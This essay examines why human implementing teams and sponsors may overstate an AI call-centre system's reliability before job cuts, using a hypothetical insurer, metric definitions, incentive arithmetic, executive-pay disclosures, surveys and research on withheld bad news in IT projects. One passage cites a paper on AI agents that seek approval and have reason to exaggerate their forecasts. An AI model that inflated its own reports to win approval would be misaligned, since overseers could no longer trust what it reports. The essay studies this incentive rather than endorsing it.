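# Why staff implementing AI automation inside firms may misreport its reliability

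## Who reports on an AI deployment, and what misreporting is

When a firm gives an AI system work that its employees used to do, such as answering customers' calls, its managers need to know how often the system gets the work right. They usually rely on the implementing team, the employees who put the system into use and report on it, and on the sponsor, the senior manager who backed the deployment and is accountable for its results. Both may have something to lose if the news is bad. Misreporting means knowingly giving a picture of the system that differs from what the reporter believes, by leaving something out or stating something false.

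Firms now cut jobs based on such reports. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, reports that Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger all announced AI-related job cuts in 2026. Some firms later hire people back because the AI performed worse than they expected, though Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common this is. To outsiders, a reversal shows only that someone's expectation was wrong, and most public cases don't reveal whether anyone inside the firm misreported.

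A hypothetical insurer uses AI to answer 100,000 calls a month from policyholders asking whether their policy covers a burst pipe or what has happened to their claim. Its 200 call centre staff take the calls that the AI passes on. Managers propose to cut 60 of those jobs, which would save $3 million a year if each job costs $50,000 a year. The proposal rests on the claim that the AI deals correctly with enough calls for the remaining 140 people to handle the rest.

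### From the call log to the boardroom

The evidence for that claim comes from the call log. Before the board votes, the vendor supplies a dashboard, the implementing team selects figures from it, the sponsor summarises them, and finance books the savings.

| | Can see for itself | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Transcripts, transfers, hang-ups, changes to its own software | Whether an answer matched the customer's policy, and what the customer did next |
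| Implementing team | Any call it chooses to check, and complaints that reach it | How the vendor's software sorts calls into solved and unsolved |
| Sponsor | The team's report and the project budget | The team's choice of figures and of calls to check |
| Finance | Payroll and the vendor's invoices | That the AI really does the work those salaries paid for |
| Board | The sponsor's paper and finance's forecast | Nearly everything beneath them |

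The dashboard's figures already depend on a judgement about what counts as success. Intercom, which sells a customer-service AI called Fin, charges $1.99 for a successful phone call and publishes its rule for counting one. A call counts if the caller asks a question, hears at least one answer, and then hangs up or loses the connection for any reason. It does not count if the caller asks for a person. In text chat, a customer who gives up in frustration after an answer counts as an "assumed resolution", unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a human. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge. A director who sees only the total is unlikely to have read these rules. Zendesk, a competitor, applies a stricter test. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a language model reads the conversation and must confirm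 that the AI satisfied the request. Zendesk still counts conversations rather than people, so it treats one customer's visits through two channels as separate interactions.

The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the AI solved the problem. The resolution rate is the share of all contacts in which the AI correctly solved the problem. A firm can calculate the containment rate from the log alone, but for the resolution rate someone has to check whether the AI's answers were right. Vendors often call a number a "resolution rate" when nobody has done that check.

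The implementing team then has to choose which metric to report. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists a resolution rate, which covers only conversations that Fin had a chance to resolve, and an automation rate, which covers all conversations. It also lists a deflection rate, which includes customers who left after reacting badly to an answer, and a recontact rate, which tracks customers who start a new conversation within one to three days. A team with room for one number on a slide must leave out the others, and may do so without meaning to mislead anyone. Unlike everyone above it, the team can still check the number against the calls by listening to a sample and comparing the AI's answers with the policy documents.

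Even the team cannot see everything. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, collects complaints from about 200 outside experts and from officials at more than ten agencies. Participants described an "information asymmetry" and said they could not see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. According to research the report reviews, the correct answers a firm needs to score a live system are often late, expensive or never available. The insurer would face this problem every day. If the AI wrongly tells a caller that the policy covers a burst pipe, nobody may notice until a claims handler refuses the claim weeks later.

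The team also needs a baseline, either performance before the AI was deployed or the performance of a comparison group without it. Human agents give wrong answers too, so the AI's error rate means little without theirs for comparison. Many firms never collect a baseline. TechFinitive's *How to beat the AI productivity trap* cites a 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC in which 61% of enterprises could not demonstrate a measurable return on AI because they had set no baseline before deployment.

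The sponsor condenses the team's report into a paragraph, and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut. Suppose the team wrote that the AI does well on routine calls and that nobody has yet tested it during a week of storms. A busy sponsor could keep only the first half without realizing that this distorts the report.

Finance staff can see to the dollar what the call centre costs and what the vendor charges, but neither figure shows whether customers got correct answers. *Finance leaders struggle to link AI spend to results* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 260 senior finance staff, 78% of whom could not fully connect AI spending to business outcomes. CloudZero, the company behind the survey, sells cost-tracking software and so has a commercial interest in that finding. The UK's National Audit Office, which has no such interest, says in its guidance that faster individual tasks do not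 automatically become savings for the whole organisation, particularly where the work still depends on approvals or human judgement. Digital Watch summarises that guidance in *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*.

The board could ask for better evidence, for instance by sending in internal audit, a unit inside the organisation that checks its operations and reports to the board or its audit committee. It could also decide in advance which figures it wants. Otherwise, the people whose project is under review choose them. Few boards set such metrics, judging by the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) from NACD, the US association of company directors. Of 146 respondents, 62% said their board had set aside agenda time for the whole board to discuss AI, and 6% said it had established metrics for management's reporting. In response to another question,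 a quarter of directors said that appropriate information and metrics were the most critical factor in overseeing AI.

### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Reliability is how often the system does the task correctly in real use, including on hard and unusual cases. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. "The AI is 90% reliable" has none of these. The insurer would have to say whether a correct answer counts as a failure if the AI also disclosed another customer's details, whether the figure covers storm weeks, and which version of the software the evidence comes from. The version matters because Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the system or its conditions materially change.

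An average can also hide consistency, the property that matters most for staffing. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate consistency from accuracy and measure it by running each task several times. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task, its consistency score on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. This score is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

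Two systems might both answer 80% of the insurer's calls correctly. One is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The insurer can find the questions it gets wrong, perhaps those about flood damage, and send them to staff. The other is right four times out of five on every question, for a consistency of 0.36, so the insurer can't safely leave any type of call to it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Stronger models have appeared since, but a report that gives only an average doesn't show how consistent they are.

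### Four reasons for a wrong report

Suppose the paper that reaches the insurer's board contains the line "The AI answers routine calls reliably", and suppose the line is false. Quite different things could have happened in the implementing team:

- Misreporting: the team leader has heard the AI misstate the terms of policies on dozens of calls, thinks it unfit for the job, and writes the line anyway.
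- Sincere optimism: the team leader has heard the same calls, takes them for teething troubles that the latest update has cured, and believes the line.
- Ignorance: the team leader has heard none of those calls, because the customers complained to the claims department and nobody there passed the complaints on.
- Bad measurement: the team leader went through the figures with care, but the dashboard counts every caller who hung up as a satisfied one.

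Only misreporting is dishonest, but the board paper reads the same in all four cases. A team that reports a containment rate as "calls resolved" may have misunderstood the number, or may have understood it and mislabelled it anyway. A team might also stop sampling calls because it fears what it would hear, and then write, truthfully, that it knows of no serious problems. If it lets the board assume that the checks continued, it is leaving out a fact that it knows and that the board would want, even though the case looks like ignorance.

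Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, draw on earlier work that splits the inaccuracy of a report into error in judging the true state of a project and bias in reporting the state as the reporter perceives it. With $T$ for the truth, $B$ for what the reporter believes and $R$ for what the report says, the split is

$$R - T = (B - T) + (R - B).$$

If a system gets 60 out of 100 tasks right, and the team believes it gets 70 right but reports 80, then half of the overstatement is honest error and half is misreporting. The two can also cancel out. If the team wrongly believes the system gets 50 right but reports 60, the reported figure is correct even though the team misreported what it believed, so an accurate report does not prove that the team was honest.

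Optimistic biasing means reporting that a deployment is going better than the reporter believes it is ($R$ above $B$). Pessimistic biasing means reporting that it is going worse, as a team might if it wanted a longer trial or a bigger budget.

Either can work by omission or by misstatement. Keil and colleagues call the first withholding, which they define as deliberately leaving out relevant metrics, facts or issues. They call the second misrepresentation, which covers false accounts of a project's condition or of the size and causes of its problems. Their study of nine IT projects in one US state government includes examples of both. Managers on one project reported delays but did not explain them, and the state paid out half of the vendor's budget when it had received a tenth of the promised functions. Managers on another reported unfinished work as complete. Withholding is harder to prove,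 because every sentence in the report may be true.

Researchers call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. The deaf effect is decision-makers' failure to act on bad news they receive. In that case, the decision may be wrong even if the report is accurate.

Ford's experience shows how hard it is to tell sincere optimism from misreporting in a real case. The carmaker put 350 veteran engineers on quality work after automated systems fell short. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, quotes Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, as saying that the company had "mistakenly" thought that AI, given Ford's design requirements, would produce a high-quality product. This may well have been sincere optimism, but Poon was describing the company's belief in hindsight, and his remark doesn't show what the people running the systems had told their managers at the time.

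### Why a report that supports job cuts is different

If an ordinary progress report is too optimistic, the firm loses some time and money and can correct course at the next review. The insurer's report supports a decision that is much harder to reverse. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) cites a survey of 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain by SHL, a company that sells employment tests. Among people whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return, 51% would want a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted assurances about their future security.

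Reversal may cost less in wages than that. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*, reports that the research firm Forrester expects half of AI layoffs to end in quiet rehiring, offshore or at lower pay. Forrester's figure is a forecast and the earlier figure comes from a survey of wishes, so neither measures what firms have paid. The insurer would also have to recruit and train people, and may never recover the experience of those who left.

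The savings from the cut also appear sooner than the AI's errors, which makes the cut look better at first. Severance pay aside, the insurer saves $250,000 in the first month by taking sixty salaries off its payroll, and finance can see this immediately. The errors appear when claims handlers refuse claims that the AI had told customers were valid, and later still when those customers complain or leave. So the first report after the cut will show nearly all of the savings and only some of the errors, even if everyone in the chain is honest.

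By then, other plans may depend on the money. Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* describes a 2026 survey of 951 companies in which 44% said they would fund new AI investments from the savings of earlier automation. Bain says those savings came in below expectations. An insurer that has already spent its $3 million on the next system has another reason not to want to hear that the first one gives wrong answers.

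The cut from 200 people to 140 also undermines the evidence for it. The insurer tested its AI while 200 people took the difficult calls and could correct mistakes before they did harm. With 140, callers wait longer for a human and more of them give up. Pan and colleagues count human oversight as part of the system, so by their standard these are new operating conditions and the old figures no longer support the claim.

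There is some evidence that staff are more likely to bias their status reports when a project is large, important and short of controls. Anandasivam and Premm found this in a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new systems in government agencies. The insurer's project is large and important, and it is also short of controls if no one outside the implementing team can listen to the calls.

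## What the implementing team gains from a favourable report

Suppose the leader of the insurer's implementing team has come to believe that the AI gets too many calls wrong for 140 people to handle the rest, and the board wants a report next week. Whether the leader would gain by overstating the AI's reliability depends on three quantities. *G* is what an honest report would cost its author, such as a lost bonus. *L* is what the author would lose if someone discovered the overstatement, and *q* is the chance of that discovery while the author is still answerable for the report. If only money matters, overstating pays when

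$$G > qL.$$

Suppose that honestly reporting an AI's unreliability would cost the leader $40,000, and being caught overstating its reliability would cost $150,000. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, the expected loss from overstating is $30,000, which is $10,000 less than the cost of honesty. If better checking raises the chance to 0.3, the expected loss is $45,000, which is $5,000 more than the cost of honesty, even though the AI is just as unreliable. The two options cost the same when the chance of discovery is about 0.27.

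This calculation leaves out the harm to the insurer and its customers. The board's decision involves $3 million a year and the answers that policyholders rely on, but the person who knows most about those answers is weighing $40,000.

The model also leaves out conscience. If lying would trouble the leader as much as losing $15,000, overstating is no longer worthwhile even when *q* is 0.2. Owing a lot to the sponsor can make it harder for the leader to embarrass them in front of the board, while loyalty to the 60 colleagues about to lose their jobs can make it harder to write a false report. A cautious leader may also fear a small chance of ruin more than the arithmetic suggests. Nobody knows the true value of *q*, so the leader has to act on a guess, which may be close to zero if several weak projects have already gone through without questions.

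The model treats the report as either honest or false, but the leader has options in between, such as leaving out the storm weeks. That might still secure most of the $40,000, and both *q* and *L* would be lower than for an outright lie because withholding is hard to prove. The model also doesn't cover a leader who sincerely believes in the AI and so has nothing to hide. The $40,000 still gives that leader a reason to interpret doubtful evidence favourably or stop looking for more.

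### How targets, bonuses and departures change the sum

In the starting case, *q* is 0.3 and the team gains more by reporting honestly. Any one of the changes below is enough to make misreporting the better option for the team. The amounts are invented.

| Situation | *G* | *q* | *L* | Gain from overstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40,000 | 0.3 | $150,000 | −$5,000 |
| A job-cut target raises the cost of honesty by half | $60,000 | 0.3 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
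| There is an even chance that the author leaves before anyone discovers the error | $40,000 | 0.15 | $150,000 | $17,500 |
| There is a one-in-three chance that the next model fixes the fault before anyone notices | $40,000 | 0.2 | $150,000 | $10,000 |

A job-cut target makes it harder for the implementing team to report honestly, because other people's plans already depend on the cuts. Ma (2026) describes in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* how firms come to set such targets. Managers who have spent heavily on AI have to show a return, and cutting staff is a quick way to produce one. Ma and colleagues studied US public companies and found that some began laying people off before investing much in AI, to free up funds for it. In such a firm, the implementing team reports on a decision that its managers have already carried out.

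The target may also raise *L*, since a false report does more damage once 60 people have lost their jobs over it. A higher *L* might deter the leader from a first overstatement, but after one, it encourages another at the next review. Telling the truth would then mean admitting that the earlier report was false, so the cost of honesty would rise from $40,000 to about $150,000.

Staff sometimes report bad news despite a target. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, says that Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's other leaders planned a reorganisation around AI and explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%. Another summary of the investigation, InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), says that over a year the number of changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220%, but the number of new or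 updated features that reached users rose by only 36%, and major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. Zuckerberg dropped a planned second wave of layoffs, partly because employees protested. Reuters worked from internal documents as well as interviews, which suggests that people at Meta were recording unwelcome results while leaders were still pursuing the plan.

The timing of a bonus matters because the AI's errors surface late. If *q* is 0.2 and the insurer pays the leader's $40,000 bonus before the errors surface, overstating is worth $10,000. If the insurer waits and pays only if the report holds up, an overstating leader has a 0.8 probability of collecting the bonus. This reduces the bonus's expected value to $32,000 and the advantage of overstating to $2,000. Few firms seem inclined to wait. According to Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026*,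 nearly half of decision-makers expect AI to pay for itself within a year, and 14% commit to a three-year horizon.

Staff turnover lowers *q* even if the error is certain to come out. A leader who has moved to another company by then may lose nothing, and a successor will have to explain the figures. A successful launch also makes such a move easier, which is one reason researchers who study IT projects have tested career ambition as a predictor of biased reporting.

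The leader may also hope that the vendor's next model will correct the errors before anyone finds them. This hope lowers the leader's estimate of *q* and eases the leader's conscience, because the report then seems premature rather than false. The hope is often reasonable because AI is improving quickly, but a later model does not help a policyholder who has already acted on a wrong answer.

Discovery also requires somebody to look. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports, from a poll of technology leaders, that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight. In those departments *q* may be very low.

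### Pay that depends on AI

It is hard to find out how much of *G* is money that a firm has formally promised for AI results. US public companies must disclose how they pay their top executives, but not how they pay the managers and engineers who install AI, so the public evidence mostly concerns sponsors and the people above them.

Explicit AI goals are rare even among top executives. In *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy*, Cockle and Haggerty (2026) reviewed the disclosures of 2,500 companies and found 65 that had put AI into executive incentive plans. Only about nine of them (14%) used an explicit AI metric. The others included AI in a broader strategic goal or in an executive's individual assessment.

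The chipmaker Qorvo comes closest to paying executives for AI savings. Batish and Gordon report in *AI as a Performance Metric* that its share-based plan for executives in fiscal 2025 gave a 20% weight to exploring and deploying AI tools that would make the organisation more productive. Qorvo said the purpose was to improve efficiency and reduce costs. On this description, executives could earn the award by deploying the tools, whether or not the savings followed.

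Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, found that most companies that include AI in executive incentive plans reward adoption, new capabilities and "transformation" rather than measurable financial results. One of them, a specialty insurer, has AI-related goals for efficiency and technology deployment in its short-term plan, and how far executives meet those goals directly affects their pay. Haggerty also notes that annual plans emphasise near-term performance, while AI investments may take longer to produce results. In Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, the pay consultant Noah Kaplan adds that AI goals appear mainly in annual bonus plans. Boards generally judge these goals qualitatively, without numerical targets set in advance, which leaves more room for the executives' own account of the results.

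The software company ClickUp linked pay to job cuts more openly. Carey reports in *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Its Workforce and Dangles $1 Million Salaries* that the company laid off about 286 of its 1,300 employees after deploying some 3,000 AI agents. The chief executive, Zeb Evans, wrote that "most savings from this change will flow directly back into the people who stay" (The American Bazaar, 2026). He offered salaries of up to $1 million to employees who achieve "outsized impact using AI". Neither account suggests that anyone at ClickUp has misreported anything, but rewards of that size increase the incentive to overstate reliability. If the insurer's leader stood to gain a raise of $200,000, and could keep it, overstating would pay even if discovery were certain and cost $150,000.

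None of these companies has disclosed a bonus that rises with the number of jobs AI removes, but they may not need one. Haggerty notes that many firms probably expect AI's benefits to show up in ordinary measures such as profitability. If a sponsor's bonus depends on profit, the sponsor benefits from the insurer's $3 million saving even if the pay plan doesn't mention AI.

Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers at large companies, run from December 2025 to January 2026. In it, 85% said their pay would depend directly on measurable AI outcomes. Dataiku sells software for managing AI, and the respondents were predicting their future pay. Still, 95% of them already briefed their boards on AI performance, and only 25% had a full real-time view of the AI agents running in their companies. Many of them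 therefore expect their pay to depend on results that they report themselves and cannot fully see.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

A firm can easily count deployments, and has much more trouble counting wrong answers that nobody has noticed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when one person has to do both kinds of work. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and receives

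$$w = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2,$$

where $a$ is a fixed wage, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured results of the tasks, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the rates of pay for them. The worker finds an hour equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If nobody can measure the second task, the firm cannot pay for it, so $b_2$ is zero. Each hour on that task then costs the worker whatever the same hour would have earned on the first, and the higher the firm sets $b_1$, the more effort moves away from the second.

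Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the firm has a good measure of one of a worker's tasks. Their example is teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking and teach to the test if their pay depends on pupils' scores. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

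The insurer measures whether the team raises the containment rate, but not whether it listens to calls and checks that the answers were right. With a bonus for containment, the team loses potential pay for every hour it spends listening, so it will listen less and find fewer errors. Its report will then mislead the board even if nobody lies.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, observed this sort of distortion at a large medical-device company in China. Fewer than 15% of the company's roughly 5,000 non-production staff tried its new AI assistant in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated failure. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% no more than 220. The researchers could read the queries, and 31% were repeats or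 unrelated to work. A manager who saw only the totals would have thought the assistant far more useful than it was.

The company later halved the target at different times in different branches, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches under the two targets. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and about 90% of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. These employees used the AI rather than installing it, and the quota measured use rather than reliability. Even so, a small penalty distorted nearly a third of the activity the company was counting.

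### When the report also decides the approval

The insurer could instead ask the team for the probability that the deployment will succeed and later pay it according to how accurate that forecast was. Economists call a payment rule strictly proper if a forecaster who cares only about the payment does best by stating exactly what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score. If the team believes the probability is $B$ but reports $R$, its expected payment is $(R-B)^2$ lower than if it had reported $B$.

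This stops working once the report also determines whether the project goes ahead. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a reporter who is scored on accuracy and also values approval. They write about AI agents that ask for permission to act and about marketplace operators, but the mathematics applies equally to an implementing team. In their running example, a project is worth approving if its chance of success is above 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 to the reporter, in the same units as the accuracy penalty.

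Suppose the board approves every project with a reported chance of at least 0.4. A team that believes its chance is 0.2 can report 0.4, lose 0.04 in accuracy and gain 0.09 from approval. Any team that believes its chance is between 0.1 and 0.4 would do the same, so the board approves many projects that it should reject.

The board can correct for this by raising the bar to 0.7. A team with a belief of 0.3 would then have to exaggerate by 0.4 to pass and would lose 0.16 by doing so, which is more than approval is worth. A team with a belief of 0.5 would lose only 0.04, so it still reports 0.7. The board approves exactly the projects it should, but every team with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. If finance treats that figure as the team's actual belief when it forecasts savings, the forecast will be too high.

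Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the board cannot remove the problem by changing its approval rule. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, all teams would exaggerate by the same amount under the Brier score, except near the ends of the scale, and the board could subtract that amount. But this rule would approve some bad projects and reject some good ones. Any rule that perfectly separates good projects from bad ones leads teams with different beliefs to give the same report, and no correction can recover what each team believed.

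To set the higher bar, the board has to know how much approval is worth to the team. If it is worth more than 0.36, which is what the team loses by claiming certainty when the true chance is 0.4, no fixed bar can separate good projects from bad ones. Approval could well be worth that much to a team whose jobs depend on the launch.

Exaggeration is also hard to detect from outcomes. The number of outcomes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the exaggeration, so detecting an exaggeration of 0.1 takes about nine times as many as detecting one of 0.3. An insurer that launches two or three AI systems a year will not collect enough outcomes while the same people are in charge.

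### How many leaders feel pressure to overstate

Surveys show that this pressure is common, though their estimates differ. *4 in 5 Tech Leaders Feel Pressure to Overstate AI Progress* (Erolin, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 501 software and engineering leaders in the United States, conducted for BairesDev. All were directors or above, had some influence over AI initiatives, and worked in organisations with at least one under way. Of these leaders, 79% at least sometimes felt pressure to overstate the progress or impact of those initiatives to satisfy executives or other stakeholders. BairesDev, where Erolin is chief technology officer, hires out software developers and offers to help firms get AI projects into production, so it benefits if readers believe such projects are in trouble.

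The research firm Futurum found a much lower figure of 30% in *The New AI Workforce*, a survey of 775 technology leaders and practitioners that asked about pressure from leadership to overstate the success of AI initiatives. Futurum also rounds this up to "1 in 3".

Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted. BairesDev's 79% includes people who feel the pressure only sometimes and covers pressure from any stakeholder, while Futurum's 30% covers only pressure from leadership. When BairesDev asked about the main source of the pressure, 46% named the board or the most senior executives, which is much closer to Futurum's result.

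The samples also differ. Futurum included practitioners, who may never have to present results to a board, while more than three-quarters of BairesDev's respondents worked in software or IT services. Within BairesDev's sample, 57% of top executives said the pressure came mainly from the board or their fellow executives, compared with 42% of directors. Top executives have their own reasons to want good news. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), 81% of US chief executives said their role was at risk if AI failed.

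Neither percentage measures how often leaders misreport. Leaders who resisted the pressure could give the same answer as those who gave in, and someone who exaggerated without being pressured might report no pressure. Still, the answers cast some doubt on other figures from the same people. In BairesDev's survey, 83% reported a positive return on AI, mostly judged by measures such as employee productivity rather than profit.

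In August 2025, the Harris Poll surveyed 812 senior data executives for Dataiku (2025), at companies in eight countries with at least $1 billion in revenue. The survey found that chief information and data officers are more likely to take the blame when failed AI causes losses (56%) than to get the credit when AI brings gains (46%). It also found that 60% of respondents feared for their jobs if AI did not deliver measurable results within two years.

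These executives expect to be blamed if the AI fails, whether or not they have misreported anything. An honest report of failure would bring the blame forward and make it certain, while a favourable one would postpone it and might avoid it altogether. Blame for failure therefore raises the gain from misreporting (*G*) as well as the loss if it is discovered (*L*). Only blame aimed specifically at misreporting raises *L* alone.

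In the same survey, 68% of the data executives said their companies' top managers overestimate how accurate AI is. Those managers may have received reports that were too favourable, or they may have received accurate ones and ignored them.

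## What research on IT projects shows about withheld bad news

Researchers were studying both possibilities in IT projects long before firms began using AI in call centres. Rosen and Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, when they wrote of people "keeping Mum about Unpleasant Messages" and showed in a laboratory experiment that people pass on bad news less readily than good. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) recounts this work and the motives the two researchers later proposed. People may keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the recipient, or because they think they are expected to. Even a team leader with no bonus at stake might hate telling a sponsor that a year's work has failed.

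### Five places where bad news can stop

Much of the research on IT projects uses a model of whistleblowing that Dozier and Miceli published in 1985, based on earlier work about why bystanders do or don't step in. In Park's version, a person who has noticed a problem decides whether someone should report it, then whether that is their own responsibility, and then whether to report it. The person they tell may still ignore the report.

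Suppose the insurer's AI tells callers with flood damage that their burst-pipe cover applies. Someone on the implementing team has to come across one of these calls and judge that the mistake is worth reporting, rather than a one-off that the next update will fix. Even then, they may assume that the claims department will report it. If they accept that the job is theirs, they have to tell the sponsor, and the sponsor has to take the news seriously enough to delay the job cuts.

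If the news has an 80% chance of getting past each of these five points, once it reaches that point, it will affect the decision about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). Making it certain to get past one of them raises this to only about 41%. An insurer that persuades its staff to speak freely will still miss most of the bad news if nobody listens to the calls or the sponsor ignores what staff say.

People are less likely to speak up about a problem when they know that colleagues have seen it too. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019) describes three studies of this "voice bystander effect" by Hussain, Shu and colleagues, including experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference.

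News may still be more likely to get out when more people know it, even if each of them is less likely to report it. For example, someone who alone knows about the flood calls might have a 60% chance of reporting them. If five people knew and decided independently, the sponsor would be less likely to hear only if each person's chance fell below about 17%.

### What people say they would do

Researchers have studied what makes people report bad news by giving participants a short story about a troubled software project and asking what they would do. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much harm would follow if the participant kept quiet and how much wrongdoing the project involved. They asked about reporting both inside and outside the organisation. According to Park, their model explained 24% of the variation in participants' answers.

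Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested whether people report problems more readily when an outside vendor is at fault and when a deadline is close. They asked 192 undergraduates to imagine working on a software product with two modules, one of which had a serious problem. In half of the versions a vendor was building the faulty module, and in the other half the participant was responsible for it. The product was due in either one month or twelve. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed checks on the story or didn't finish the questionnaire, which left 159.

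Park's dissertation includes an earlier version of the study, with these effect sizes:

| Influence | Effect on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor at fault | Belief that somebody ought to report | 0.35 |
| Vendor at fault | Willingness to report | 0.16 |
| Sense of urgency | Belief that somebody ought to report | 0.22 |
| Sense of urgency | Feeling of personal responsibility to report | 0.12 |
| Belief that somebody ought to report | Feeling of personal responsibility to report | 0.61 |
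| Feeling of personal responsibility to report | Willingness to report | 0.49 |

The sizes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. When the belief that somebody ought to report is one standard deviation stronger, for example, the feeling of personal responsibility is 0.61 of a standard deviation stronger. Multiplying along each route and adding the routes together gives the total effect on willingness to report. For vendor fault this is

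$$0.16 + 0.35 \times 0.61 \times 0.49 \approx 0.26,$$

and for urgency it is

$$(0.22 \times 0.61 + 0.12) \times 0.49 \approx 0.12.$$

Both effects are modest, and the whole model explains 32% of the variation in willingness. A real deadline might matter more than the experiment suggests, because participants with one month left felt only somewhat more urgency than those with twelve. They rated it 6.4 out of 7, compared with about 5.

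The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the study is good evidence that blame and urgency affect what people say they would do. It is weaker evidence for the links between one belief and the next, because participants reported all their beliefs in a single questionnaire.

*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. It confirmed that people who think somebody should report bad news feel more responsible for doing so, though only for reporting inside the organisation. But the people who felt more responsible were *more* reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. Greater perceived risk also did not reliably make people think that the project's status ought to be reported. A firm that teaches its staff to feel responsible for reporting bad news therefore can't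 be sure that they will tell their managers.

In another of Park's experiments, participants read a story in which they discovered a software bug a week before release. The bug could either give cancer patients a lethal dose of radiation or bankrupt people who used an automatic investment program, and it affected either 99% of users or one in a billion. The number of users at risk changed how serious participants thought the bug was, but whether it could kill or bankrupt those users did not. Participants who scored higher on a test of personal morality were more willing to report the bug, but talkative participants were not.

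Participants in this experiment also read that their company had fired employees for reporting such news, and that nobody would know if they kept quiet. Their average willingness to report was still about 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they risked nothing by giving that answer in a questionnaire.

Being able to blame a vendor may not make people in every country more willing to report bad news. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that gave participants in the United States and South Korea the same kind of story. The Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame a vendor, but there was no significant effect among the Koreans. When the story offered nobody else to blame, the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute the contrast to different ideas about saving face. However, a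 significant result in one country and a non-significant one in the other do not by themselves establish that the countries differ, because the Korean sample may have been too noisy to reveal the effect.

### What project managers say they have done

Surveys come closer to real behaviour, although they rely on people's own accounts of it. By one estimate, 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased, and the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of 100 reports, 40 would then be more optimistic than the writer's actual view, 20 would be more pessimistic, and 40 would be honest.

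The estimate comes from a line of work that includes Snow, Keil and Wallace's *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007). Published descriptions of how it was produced conflict. *Pitfalls* presents it as the result of reviewing the records of 56 experienced project managers. In their paper on status reporting in state government, published the same year, the same four researchers trace it to a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. They also say there that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. The 60% is therefore best treated as a model's estimate rather than a count of biased reports.

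A related model is useful for a different reason. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) combines honest error with optimistic biasing, and finds that the biasing has a heavy influence on how far reports stray from the truth. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the insurer's AI is unfit for the job, and the team has a 20% chance of failing to notice. If it does notice, there is a 40% chance that it tells the board the AI is fit anyway. The board then hears that the AI is fit with probability

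$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

Better testing that halves the chance of an honest mistake lowers this figure only to 0.46, because the team then knows about more problems that it may hide. Halving the chance that the team hides what it knows lowers the figure to 0.36.

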